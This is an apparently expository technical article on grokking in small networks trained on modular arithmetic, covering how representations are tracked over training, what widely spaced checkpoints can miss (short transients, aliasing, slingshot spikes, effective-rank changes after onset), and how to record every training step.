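# Tracking internal representations through every training step in grokking

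## Grokking and what counts as a representation trajectory

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network fits its training data early but for a long time does little better than guessing on examples it has never seen. Then, as training continues with the same settings, it learns to answer those correctly too. Researchers have studied the effect mainly in small networks that learn arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, where a run needs only one graphics card and the experimenter can list the correct answer to every possible question. Many explanations of the delay hold that the network's representations, the vectors it uses to encode its inputs, become organized while its accuracy stays flat. Testing these explanations requires a record of the vectors over the course of training. Most published records consist of copies of the network saved at intervals, in some cases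 only two copies. Tracking representations through every training step is an attempt to eliminate the gaps between copies.

### The task and its two curves

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) on a random part of a binary operation's table and tested whether it could fill in the rest. Each number enters as a separate symbol, without its digits, so the network starts with no information that 5 comes after 4.

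The best-known experiment in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 training steps, where each step is one update of the weights by the optimizer. Accuracy on the withheld half hardly moved until step 100,000 and reached a similar level only near step one million.

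Later work has mostly used addition. (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so with p = 12 the sum of 10 and 3 is 1, as on a clock face. For a prime p there are p² ordered pairs (a, b), which the experimenter splits at random into a training set and a test set. With p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 for training and 7,527 for testing. The test set contains every pair left out of training, so test accuracy has none of the sampling error it has in ordinary machine learning.

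Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. They used the whole training set for each update, so one training step was one epoch, and trained for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy approached 100% after roughly 10,000 epochs.

Their optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Weight decay matters a good deal here, but its role depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, but Power and colleagues saw it in the division run above, which they trained without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. On another task, they found that adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most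 of the other changes they tried. The size of the training set matters too. On the multiplication table of the permutation group S₅, with around 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. Researchers can therefore control, within limits, how much training there will be to record by choosing the training fraction.

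### Numbers on circles

An embedding is a learned vector that stands for one number. The network keeps a table with a row $E_a$ for each a from 0 to p − 1, starts the rows at random values and adjusts them like any other weights. Hidden activations are the outputs of the units in the middle of the network while it processes a particular pair. In the two-layer network that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyze, the whole computation fits on one line:

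$$f(a,b)=\sum_m v_m\,\sigma\big(u_m\cdot(E_a+E_b)\big)$$

Hidden unit m multiplies the summed embeddings by its input weights $u_m$ and applies a nonlinear function σ, typically one that replaces negative values with zero. This gives the hidden activation, which scales the unit's output weights $v_m$. Summing the scaled weights over all units gives p scores, or logits, one per candidate answer, and the answer with the largest score is the prediction. Unlike this multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no attention mechanism, a transformer receives the two embeddings as a sequence and combines them through attention first.

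Nanda and colleagues took their trained transformer apart and found that it had placed the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the embedding of a contains the pair $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, which is a point on a circle at angle $w_k a$. Call the angles of the two inputs $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers then add them by the school identities

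$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the output layer gives each candidate c a score proportional to $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which peaks when c is the right answer.

When p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers sit 72° apart: 0 at 0°, 1 at 72°, 2 at 144°, 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. To add 3 and 4, we apply the identities to their coordinates, (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). This gives a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which is the point for 2, at 144°. The correct answer, 2 (7 mod 5), scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81.

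With five numbers, one circle easily separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With 113 numbers, neighbours on a circle are only about 3° apart, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The trained network widens this gap by using several circles at once and adding up their cosines in the logits. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, it used five circles, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full 113, but on the circle with frequency 35 it lands almost opposite the right answer and scores −0.99. The evidence that the network computes this way is strong for that run. A sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, and when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while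 removing all the others slightly improved it.

Other networks use the same circles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the angle-adding procedure the Clock and describe a second one, the Pizza, which they found in a transformer with its attention held constant. The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two embeddings, and its scores carry an extra factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. In the five-number example, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2, and the right answer scores 1 each time under the Clock but 1, 0.81 and 0.31 under the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues also found networks whose embeddings form lines or more tangled curves. How deep the difference between Clock and Pizza goes is debatable, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats them as low-level variants of one abstract procedure.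 Both start from circular embeddings, so anyone recording a run needs the logits or something else computed from pairs, as well as the embedding table, to tell them apart.

### A definition

Fix a set of inputs X and let $\theta_t$ be the network's weights after t training steps. Let h be the map from an input to the vectors of interest, say the activations of one hidden layer. The representation at step t is then

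$$R_t = h(X;\theta_t)$$

and the representation trajectory of a run of T steps is the ordered sequence $R_0, R_1, \ldots, R_T$.

If the vectors are embeddings, X is the list of p numbers and $R_t$ is the embedding table, which is how Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) define a representation in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, this table has 113 rows and 128 columns. If the vectors are hidden activations, each row corresponds to a pair of numbers. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) define a table with one row for each of the p² input pairs, both training and held-out, and one column per hidden unit. At p = 31 with 512 units, that is 961 × 512 numbers for a single step. The held-out rows are used only for measurement. Few other tasks allow X to include every possible input.

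$X$ has to stay the same throughout. If the inputs changed from one step to the next, a difference between $R_t$ and $R_{t+1}$ would reflect both the update and the change in inputs.

Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, works with the same object in networks that learn other tasks. She collects hidden activations on n fixed examples at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one training step), subtracts their mean, and forms the covariance matrix scaled to have trace 1. The trajectory is the sequence of these matrices $\rho_0, \ldots, \rho_T$. This deliberately discards the average activation and overall scale, but it also discards which input sits where. In the five-number example, the circle of frequency 1 has the numbers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the circle of frequency 2 has them in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, but their covariance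 matrices are identical. A network that moved from the first circle to the second would show no net change in $\rho$, even though every number except 0 had changed place.

### Four kinds of record

Papers on training dynamics use the word trajectory for several different things, and the differences decide what a record can support.

A weight trajectory is the sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots$, or the saved part of it. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) logs attention and feedforward weight matrices every 200 steps in its runs on a formal bracket language, which gives about 101 snapshots per random seed. Weights and representations can change quite independently. Changing the output layer alters the weights and the predictions but leaves every hidden activation unchanged. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections moves the network to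 a distant point in weight space, but it computes the same function and only two columns of the hidden table are exchanged. Embeddings are the awkward case because the embedding table is both a block of the weights and a representation.

Researchers usually compute a representation trajectory from saved weights. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) uses checkpoints saved every 500 steps over 60,000 steps, and extracts from them the learned token vectors and the hidden states after each layer on the test set. With the weights and inputs, researchers can later compute the activations of any layer, including ones they hadn't planned to study, but they generally can't recover the weights from saved activations.

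A scalar curve tracks a single number at each logged step. The number may come from the weights, like the parameter norm that *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) logs every 20 steps. It may also come from activations, like the spectral entropy that *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) computes every 100 steps on 512 fixed training inputs. Spectral entropy describes how evenly a representation spreads over its directions. Progress measures, which change gradually while accuracy stays flat, are scalar curves as well. Scalar curves take little compute and are easy to plot, but they can leave out a great deal. For instance, the two circles in the five-number example also share an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions a matrix uses) of 2.

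Training loss can also stay nearly flat while a network's internal representation changes substantially. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 one-hidden-layer networks at p = 31, using an unusual optimizer that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient gets. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss in each run varied by less than 8%. Over the same window, the share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to about 12%, and held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs and without putting the layer into the network. It reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs at update 6,500, more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

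Finally, a study may keep only a few chosen snapshots. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) saves two checkpoints per run, one when training accuracy first reaches 99% and one at the end, in runs that may last 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues plot a transformer's embeddings at several stages of training and see a circle appear as the network generalizes. Such snapshots can show that a structure was present at a given step, and comparing two can show that something changed between them, but not the order or speed of the changes. The representation may also still be changing when a snapshot is taken. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found that the effective rank of an MLP's embeddings at the moment of grokking was three to five times the value it reached after long further training.

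Researchers use "trajectory" loosely, so a reader learns little from the word alone. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026), which studies ordinary training rather than grokking, sorts runs into types of trajectory by following the rank of hidden activations at epochs such as 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200. This gives a scalar curve with only a handful of early points.

### Every step, and what lies between steps

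The checkpoint interval is the number of training steps between consecutive checkpoints or logged measurements. A record at every step has an interval of 1. A dense grid has a regular interval short enough to put many points inside the change under study. Selected checkpoints are chosen by hand or because they mark an event, such as the first step with 99% training accuracy.

Whether measurements are dense enough depends on the change being studied. In the spectral entropy runs, the networks memorized their training data by about step 200 and grokked, on average, at step 14,260. Measuring every 100 steps gives about 140 readings between those two points, which is plenty for tracking a slow drift, but only about two during memorization.

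A single study can also measure different quantities at different intervals. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan evaluate the variation of the training loss at every update in a window, but in their deeper networks they check whether each training pair is still correct only every 20 updates.

Some quantities depend by definition on the interval between checkpoints. Krishnagopal measures the length of a trajectory by adding up the distances between consecutive checkpoints. Leaving out a checkpoint replaces two segments with one straight line, so the measured length can only decrease or stay the same. For this reason, she repeats her path measurements with some checkpoints removed.

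Recording every step exhausts what there is to record. In its plainest form, training computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where L is the loss and η the learning rate, and no state exists between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$. Theorists nevertheless like to treat training as continuous motion. Liu and colleagues model embeddings with a differential equation and convert its time into training steps by dividing by the learning rate. The usual justification is gradient flow, the smooth path $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$ that gradient descent approaches as the learning rate goes to zero.

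The gradient flow approximation has a known limit at realistic learning rates. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that gradient descent follows the flow as long as η stays below 2 divided by the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Above that threshold, gradient descent departs from the flow. For example, on the one-dimensional loss $\lambda x^2/2$, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 2.1, x goes from 1 to −1.1, 1.21 and −1.33, changing sign and growing at each step, while the flow decays smoothly to zero. Saving only every second step would hide the sign changes. In a real network, the sharpness adjusts and the oscillation stays bounded. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives a smooth curve for this regime, but the curve describes the path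 averaged over the oscillations. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a limit in which gradient descent formally converges to that averaged curve.

The threshold of 2 divided by the sharpness applies to plain gradient descent, so it does not apply directly to most grokking experiments, which use AdamW. The caution about smooth curves still applies, because a line drawn through checkpoints 500 steps apart is an interpolation, and even a record of every step is a list of separate states that may not lie close to a smooth path.

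## What selected checkpoints can miss

Saving a network every few hundred steps can miss a change that starts and finishes between two saves, or one that happens after the last save. The first risk depends partly on how long the change lasts compared with the interval between saves.

### Short events and their dates

Suppose that a run has a checkpoint every Δ steps, and that some feature of the representation appears, lasts w steps and disappears. If the feature is equally likely to begin at any point between two checkpoints, the chance that at least one checkpoint falls inside it is

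$$P=\min(1,\,w/\Delta)$$

If checkpoints are saved every 250 steps, the chance that one falls inside a 16-step transient is 6.4%, because only 16 of the 250 possible starting points put a checkpoint there. Yudin recorded a 16-step accuracy crossing in a grokking run, so changes this short do occur. With ten seeds whose timing varies independently, the chance that at least one run has a checkpoint inside the transient is still only 48%. Even then, the researcher would have one odd reading between two normal ones, which looks like noise. If the reading is genuine, it shows only that the transient lasted fewer than 500 steps. To guarantee k readings inside a transient of w steps, the interval can be no longer than w/k, so five readings of a 16-step transient require a checkpoint every three steps.

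Selected checkpoints also make the timing of events less precise. If checkpoints are saved every Δ steps, a researcher can only date an event to the first checkpoint that shows it, which may be up to Δ − 1 steps late. Suppose a circle forms in the embeddings at step 10,020 and test accuracy passes 90% at step 10,240. With checkpoints every 250 steps, both changes first appear at step 10,250, so the researcher can't tell which came first. If they had happened at steps 10,250 and 10,251 instead, the recorded lag would be 250 steps when the true lag was 1. The recorded lag between two events can therefore be wrong by up to Δ − 1 steps in either direction.

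Averaging over seeds can remove this error if the events fall at random relative to the grid. If the true lag is 50 steps, about four runs in five will show a lag of 0 and the fifth will show 250, which averages to 50. No single run shows a lag near 50, though, so averaging recovers the mean lag but gives little information about how the lag varies.

Measuring different quantities at different intervals is worse, because it can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a researcher logs accuracy every 100 steps but computes the rank of the embeddings every 500. If the rank drops at step 10,010 and accuracy rises at step 10,310, the rise first appears in the log at step 10,400 and the drop at step 10,500.

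### Oscillations that change their period

Sampling can also make an oscillation look slower than it is, an effect called aliasing. If a quantity repeats every 60 steps and a researcher measures it every 50, each measurement comes five-sixths of a cycle after the last, which looks the same as one-sixth of a cycle backwards. The measurements therefore repeat every six intervals, or 300 steps, and the researcher can't tell from them alone that the true period is 60 steps rather than 300.

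Measuring at any even interval hides an oscillation with a period of two steps. If a value is 1 at even steps and −1 at odd steps, measuring it every 250 steps from step 0 gives 1 every time. The plot is flat at 1, although the true average is 0. This mistake is easy to make because researchers often choose round numbers, which are usually even. The studies described above that log every 20, 100, 200 or 500 steps would all miss such an oscillation.

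### Checkpoints chosen from the accuracy curve

Choosing checkpoints by accuracy is sensible for comparing two states of the network, but it is a problem when the researcher then claims that the representation changed *at* grokking.

Comparing two checkpoints can make almost any slow drift look like part of grokking. Suppose a measure falls steadily from 100 at step 0 to 0 at step 20,000 for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and the network memorizes at step 200 and generalizes at step 10,000. The measure will be 99 and 50 at those steps, and a figure that labels them "memorized" and "generalized" will suggest that the drop belongs to grokking. A third checkpoint halfway between them would help a little, but a researcher who places all the extra checkpoints around the jump in accuracy will find most of the visible detail there too.

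Accuracy can also determine when the record ends. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), runs can last up to 200,000 steps but stop once test accuracy exceeds 98% at three consecutive evaluations. This saves computation in a study of how networks reach generalization, but it leaves almost no record of how the representation changes afterwards.

### Slingshots

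This arithmetic matters because grokking runs can contain fast changes. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) give the best-documented example in *The Slingshot Mechanism*. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division without weight decay, using Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size. The network fitted its training data by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000.

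During this long wait, the output layer went through repeated cycles. Its weights grew rapidly in overall size while the training loss stayed low. Then the loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples again, and the growth levelled off. Thilak and colleagues call one such cycle a slingshot. They also measured how much the hidden activations changed from each step to the next, relative to their size:

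$$\frac{\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

The activations changed little while the output weights grew, then changed rapidly as the weights stopped growing and reached a plateau. A log with widely spaced entries could show the cycles in weight size, because each phase lasts many steps. Measuring the rapid change in the activations requires comparing consecutive steps.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes to rounding. The networks used float32, a number format with about seven significant digits, and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Once the right answer's score exceeds the others by about 16, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and its gradient to exactly 0. The wrong answers keep tiny gradients, because float32 can represent a very small number on its own but rounds it away when it is added to 1. The gradients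 then no longer sum to zero across the answers, and this imbalance makes the average feature and the average output weight grow exponentially.

With hardly any gradient left, Adam's running average of gradient size shrinks. Eventually the lead of the right answer drops below the threshold for a few examples, and their gradients return. Adam then divides these gradients by a number that is far too small. Liu, Cao and colleagues work through an example in which the typical gradient goes from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ in a single step. Adam's average of the gradient becomes 1.46 × 10⁻⁸ and its estimate of gradient size 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, so with a learning rate of 0.001 each weight moves by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. They observed updates of this size at the spike, compared with about 10⁻⁵ just before it. This 40-fold jump happens in one step, so checkpoints saved every 250 steps have a 0.4% chance of capturing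 it, although the damage to the loss makes it easier to notice afterwards.

The evidence for the rounding explanation is strong. Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision removed the spikes, and so did forcing the gradients to cancel. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) rewrote the loss so that the small term is never added to 1, and the slingshots disappeared in their runs too.

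It is less clear whether slingshots help generalization. Thilak and colleagues found that, without regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. On modular division, Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy jump with each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) treats the slingshot as a functional part of grokking that injects variance the network needs to satisfy a stability constraint.

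Slingshots can't be necessary for grokking in general. Nanda and colleagues saw pronounced slingshots in two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer models grokked without any. Thilak and colleagues got similar generalization sooner by adding weight decay, and saw no clear slingshots in those runs. Spikes can also do harm. When Barron and colleagues trained a network on a² + b² mod 97 without weight decay, a single spike near step 1,250 cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the run with the corrected loss rose smoothly to 85%. They suggest that spikes seem to help in other set-ups because of normalization before the output layer. In those set-ups, each spike enlarges the weights, which makes later updates relatively smaller, much like lowering the learning rate.

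Weight decay doesn't reliably prevent slingshots either. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, Barron and colleagues still saw repeated drops and rebounds with the standard loss, and final test accuracy averaged 94% over five seeds, compared with 100% for the corrected loss. Their explanation involves ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With weight decay, the lead of the right answer settles at about ln(1/ε). For the default ε of 10⁻⁸ this is 18.4, just past the float32 threshold, which they put at 16.6. For an ε of 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, so the network settles before it reaches the threshold. A default setting that few papers discuss can therefore determine whether a run contains fast events. A record of every step would include these events but wouldn't show that they are artefacts of the number format, which takes a second run with a more precise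 loss to find out.

### Oscillation from step to step

Plain gradient descent also has a fast oscillation that doesn't depend on rounding. It begins once the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, and it changes sign at every step. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports that, while training is stable, the sharpness tends to keep rising until it reaches this threshold, then hovers at or just above it.

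In one of its experiments, on 5,000 images, the learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. After the sharpness crossed that threshold, the weights oscillated by growing amounts for about 215 updates. The oscillations were at first too small to disturb the loss, but then it spiked. The loss continued to fall unevenly over the next several hundred updates. Saving a checkpoint every 250 updates would have captured at most one during the build-up. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, raises the threshold but doesn't remove the effect. For standard momentum at the common setting of 0.9, the threshold is 3.8 divided by the learning rate.

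Later work separates the fast motion from a slower drift. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes a two-step oscillation whose average drifts slowly towards lower sharpness. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the process in continuous time and reproduces both the loss spikes and the oscillation of the sharpness. Widely spaced checkpoints can be enough to follow the drift, but if they are an even number of steps apart, they show one side of the oscillation instead of its average. For training on small random batches, *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that the sharpness measured on batches also hovers around 2 divided by the learning rate, with occasional short spikes when several unusually sharp batches come in a row.

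How much of this carries over to grokking is uncertain. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls late in training, because the loss flattens as the network's predictions become confident. The oscillation should therefore appear early, not during the long plateau after memorization. A test by Liu, Cao and colleagues is consistent with this. Their narrow network had loss spikes both early and late in training, but in 64-bit precision only the early oscillations remained.

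Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, give more direct evidence of oscillation in grokking runs. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition with AdamW, using the whole training set for each update. The model memorized half the addition table in under 300 steps and generalized at around step 7,000, and its learning curves visibly oscillated. They then varied the learning rate and weight decay and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps. The way this measure varied across settings resembled the way validation accuracy at step 10,000 varied, so they proposed early oscillation as a predictor of grokking that takes little compute.

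The oscillations need more testing as a predictor, because the resemblance is between two heat maps, and Notsawo and colleagues note that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without producing grokking. But a log with an interval of 200 steps has only two readings in that window, too few for anyone to have proposed the predictor.

### Effective rank and its variants

A record can also mislead because it ends too early, and the fullest study of that problem measures effective rank. Every matrix has a list of singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots$, which give the amount of stretch along each of its independent directions. To compute the effective rank, turn them into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and take the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

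$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If n directions have equal shares, the result is n. If one direction has everything, it is 1.

Two ways of computing the shares are common. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced the measure, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them. Others, including Truong, square the singular values first, which gives the large ones more weight. For singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the unsquared shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the effective rank is about 3.5. The squared shares are 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the effective rank is about 2.3.

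Related measures differ even more. The participation ratio squares the sum of the squared singular values and divides the result by the sum of their fourth powers, which here gives 144/84, or about 1.7. The stable rank divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, which gives 12/9, or about 1.3. The ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero direction equally, is 4. The two versions of effective rank differ by a factor of 1.5 for this matrix, so comparing values across papers is risky unless both state which version they used.

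### Reading the rank at onset

In a preprint, Truong asked whether the effective rank of the embeddings at grokking onset matches its value after much more training. He defined onset as the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90%. The main experiments used a two-layer MLP on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six seeds per setting and 200,000 steps per run. Throughout each run, he held the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of the size that an unconstrained network has when it groks. He tested nine multiples for addition, from 1.00 to 1.40, and seven for multiplication.

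In every setting that generalized fully, the rank went on falling after onset. The median ratio of onset rank to final rank was 3.3, and some cases fell outside the threefold to fivefold range mentioned earlier. Truong repeated the test with ordinary weight decay, without fixing the size of the weights, and added parity, a task that asks whether a count is odd or even. These are some of his approximate readings:

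| Set-up | Rank at onset | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, weight size 1.00 | 46 | 42 |
| Addition, weight size 1.05 | 48 | 12 |
| Addition, settings that grokked fastest | 50 | 7 |
| Addition, setting that grokked slowest | 10 | 4 |
| Addition, ordinary weight decay (median) | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, ordinary weight decay (median) | 35 | 18 |
| Parity, ordinary weight decay (median) | 23 | 3 |

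The top two rows show most clearly why measuring rank only at onset can mislead. The onset ranks were 46 and 48, so a researcher could reasonably conclude that the two networks had equally complex embeddings. One network then compressed to a quarter of its onset rank, while the other's rank barely changed. The two also differed in final accuracy, as the network whose rank barely changed levelled off near 99% and never generalized completely.

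Truong dated the compression by taking the average rank over the last tenth of training as the final level and finding the first step at which the rank had completed 90% of its fall from the onset value. The median lag was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. The lag depends on the threshold, rising to about 25,000 steps at 95% and dropping to about 11,000 at 80%. On the MLP, the lag stayed above 10,000 steps for every threshold he tried.

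The result was milder in a one-layer transformer. The rank of its embeddings at onset was about 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value, and the median lag was 27,000 steps, or 63% of the time to onset. These runs were erratic. With three seeds per setting, 16 of 21 runs with a fixed weight size and 14 of 18 with ordinary weight decay reached 90% test accuracy, and some of the settings left in the analysis had only one successful seed.

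Truong then looked for what controls the lag by comparing a transformer with and without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales each vector of activations to a standard mean and spread. By onset, 87% of the total fall in rank had happened without LayerNorm, but only 25% with it, leaving the rank at 3.2 times its final value. The MLP was in between, at 66%. The reason for LayerNorm's effect remains unknown. Truong tested one possible explanation, that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings. In a test fixed in advance, he used a simpler operation that only rescales the embeddings on input. That network had completed 90% of its compression by onset, contrary to the explanation.

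The LayerNorm comparison had few seeds and ran for only 60,000 steps. Truong treats the direction of the effect as the finding and the exact figures as unsettled. That seems right, and the 3.2 figure in particular needs replication.

Truong's most awkward result is that an apparent final value can be temporary. In MLPs with weak weight decay, the rank was about 22 at onset and stayed on a plateau for a long time. Then the overall size of the weights roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. If training had stopped on the plateau, the network would have seemed to have converged. Truong's procedure therefore checks whether the supposed final level is stable, but no such check can rule out another collapse after the run has ended.

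### Spacing errors and stopping errors

These results mostly support longer training runs rather than saving every step, because the error Truong documents comes from stopping or reading the value too early. A researcher who saved every step up to onset would have missed the entire 18,000-step compression. Saving every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000 would have shown it clearly with only 41 checkpoints, counting the start. The measured lag would have been uncertain by up to 5,000 steps, but it would still have been at least 13,000. Truong leaves testing how many checkpoints are needed after onset to future work, and says he knows of no published study that reached a reversed conclusion by reading the rank at onset.

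Spacing errors need a different remedy, though they may not need one when changes are slow. If the rank falls by 40 over 18,000 steps at an even pace, it changes by less than 0.6 between checkpoints 250 steps apart. Linear interpolation between checkpoints would be accurate enough for most purposes, and saving 250 times as many would mainly use more disk space. For checkpoints $\Delta$ steps apart, the interpolation error is at most $\Delta^2 M/8$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter, so extra checkpoints soon add little for smooth curves.

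This reply is correct and covers much of what researchers measure in grokking, but it requires knowing M. A researcher can't estimate M from the widely spaced points alone, because a 16-step transient or a two-step oscillation could make M large without changing those points. Slingshots also show that one run can have tens of thousands of quiet steps and then an update 40 times larger than the one before. Researchers therefore have to record at least part of a run densely before they can say that the rest didn't need it.

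## Recording a run densely enough

Grokking networks are small enough that a researcher can save every step of a run on an ordinary hard disk. Doing so mainly takes planning. The researcher has to fix the inputs, choose what to save, decide what to measure during training, and make the run reproducible.

### What to save

The researcher must measure the representation on the same probe inputs throughout the run, but these needn't include every pair. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and measured their hidden activations on the same 512 held-out pairs throughout. He measured gradients on 512 training pairs, because the optimizer uses only training data. In a transformer, the researcher must also choose a layer and a position in the input sequence, usually the last position,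 where the network gives its answer.

Consider a one-layer transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues trained, with p = 113, width 128, 512 MLP neurons and 40,000 steps. It has about 226,000 weights: 131,000 in the MLP, 66,000 in attention, and the rest in the embedding and output tables. At four bytes per number, the storage comes to:

| Record | Per step | 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 58 KB | 2.3 GB |
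| All weights | 0.9 MB | 36 GB |
| All weights and the optimizer's state | 2.7 MB | 108 GB |
| MLP activations on 512 pairs | 1.0 MB | 42 GB |
| MLP activations on all 12,769 pairs | 26 MB | 1 TB |

Saving the weights is the best choice for most purposes. They take up less space than the activations of a single layer on 512 pairs, and every activation in the run can be recomputed from them in roughly the time training took. Each training step runs about 3,830 pairs, 30% of the total, forwards and backwards through the network. By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so one training step takes about as much compute as a forward pass over all 12,769 pairs.

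Saving the weights in a 16-bit format would halve the storage, but rounding would hide the small changes that an every-step record is meant to capture. Near 0.5, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart. A weight that moves by 0.00001 per step would appear unchanged for about 49 steps and then jump.

The optimizer's state triples the storage because AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight. A researcher needs this state to resume training from a checkpoint, but not to compute representations. Two consecutive sets of weights also reveal a good deal about what the optimizer did. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, rearranges the AdamW update to give

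$$\hat u_t=-\frac{W_{t+1}-W_t}{\eta_t}-\lambda W_t$$

where $W_t$ is the weights, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, λ the weight decay coefficient and $\hat u_t$ the direction in which the optimizer moved the weights before weight decay. The identity is exact, but it only works for consecutive steps. This suggests a cheap improvement for anyone who can't save everything, which is to save checkpoints in adjacent pairs. Saving two neighbouring steps every 250 steps takes about 290 MB for the run above and gives the exact one-step change at 160 points. Saving three neighbouring steps would also reveal an oscillation that changes sign at every step.

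Recording a run this densely depends on the network being small. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) analyzed public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and 101 of them filled 28.5 GB. Saving all 143,000 training steps would take about 40 TB.

### During training or afterwards

A researcher can measure the network while it trains and keep only the results, or save the weights and measure later. Measuring during training takes almost no disk space, but the researcher has to know in advance what to measure. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) repeated all their transformer runs with a checkpoint every 250 steps to follow changes over time. This was practical because each run lasted only 25,000 steps.

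Measuring during training can also change the run. If the code that picks probe inputs shares a random number generator with the code that picks training batches, measuring more often changes which batches the network gets, so each needs its own generator.

Step labels also need care, because a typical training loop computes the loss from $\theta_t$, updates the weights and then saves $\theta_{t+1}$. If it labels both the loss and the saved weights as step t, the weights are one step ahead of the loss. This hardly matters when checkpoints are 250 steps apart, but in an every-step record it creates a false one-step lag between the loss and anything computed from the weights.

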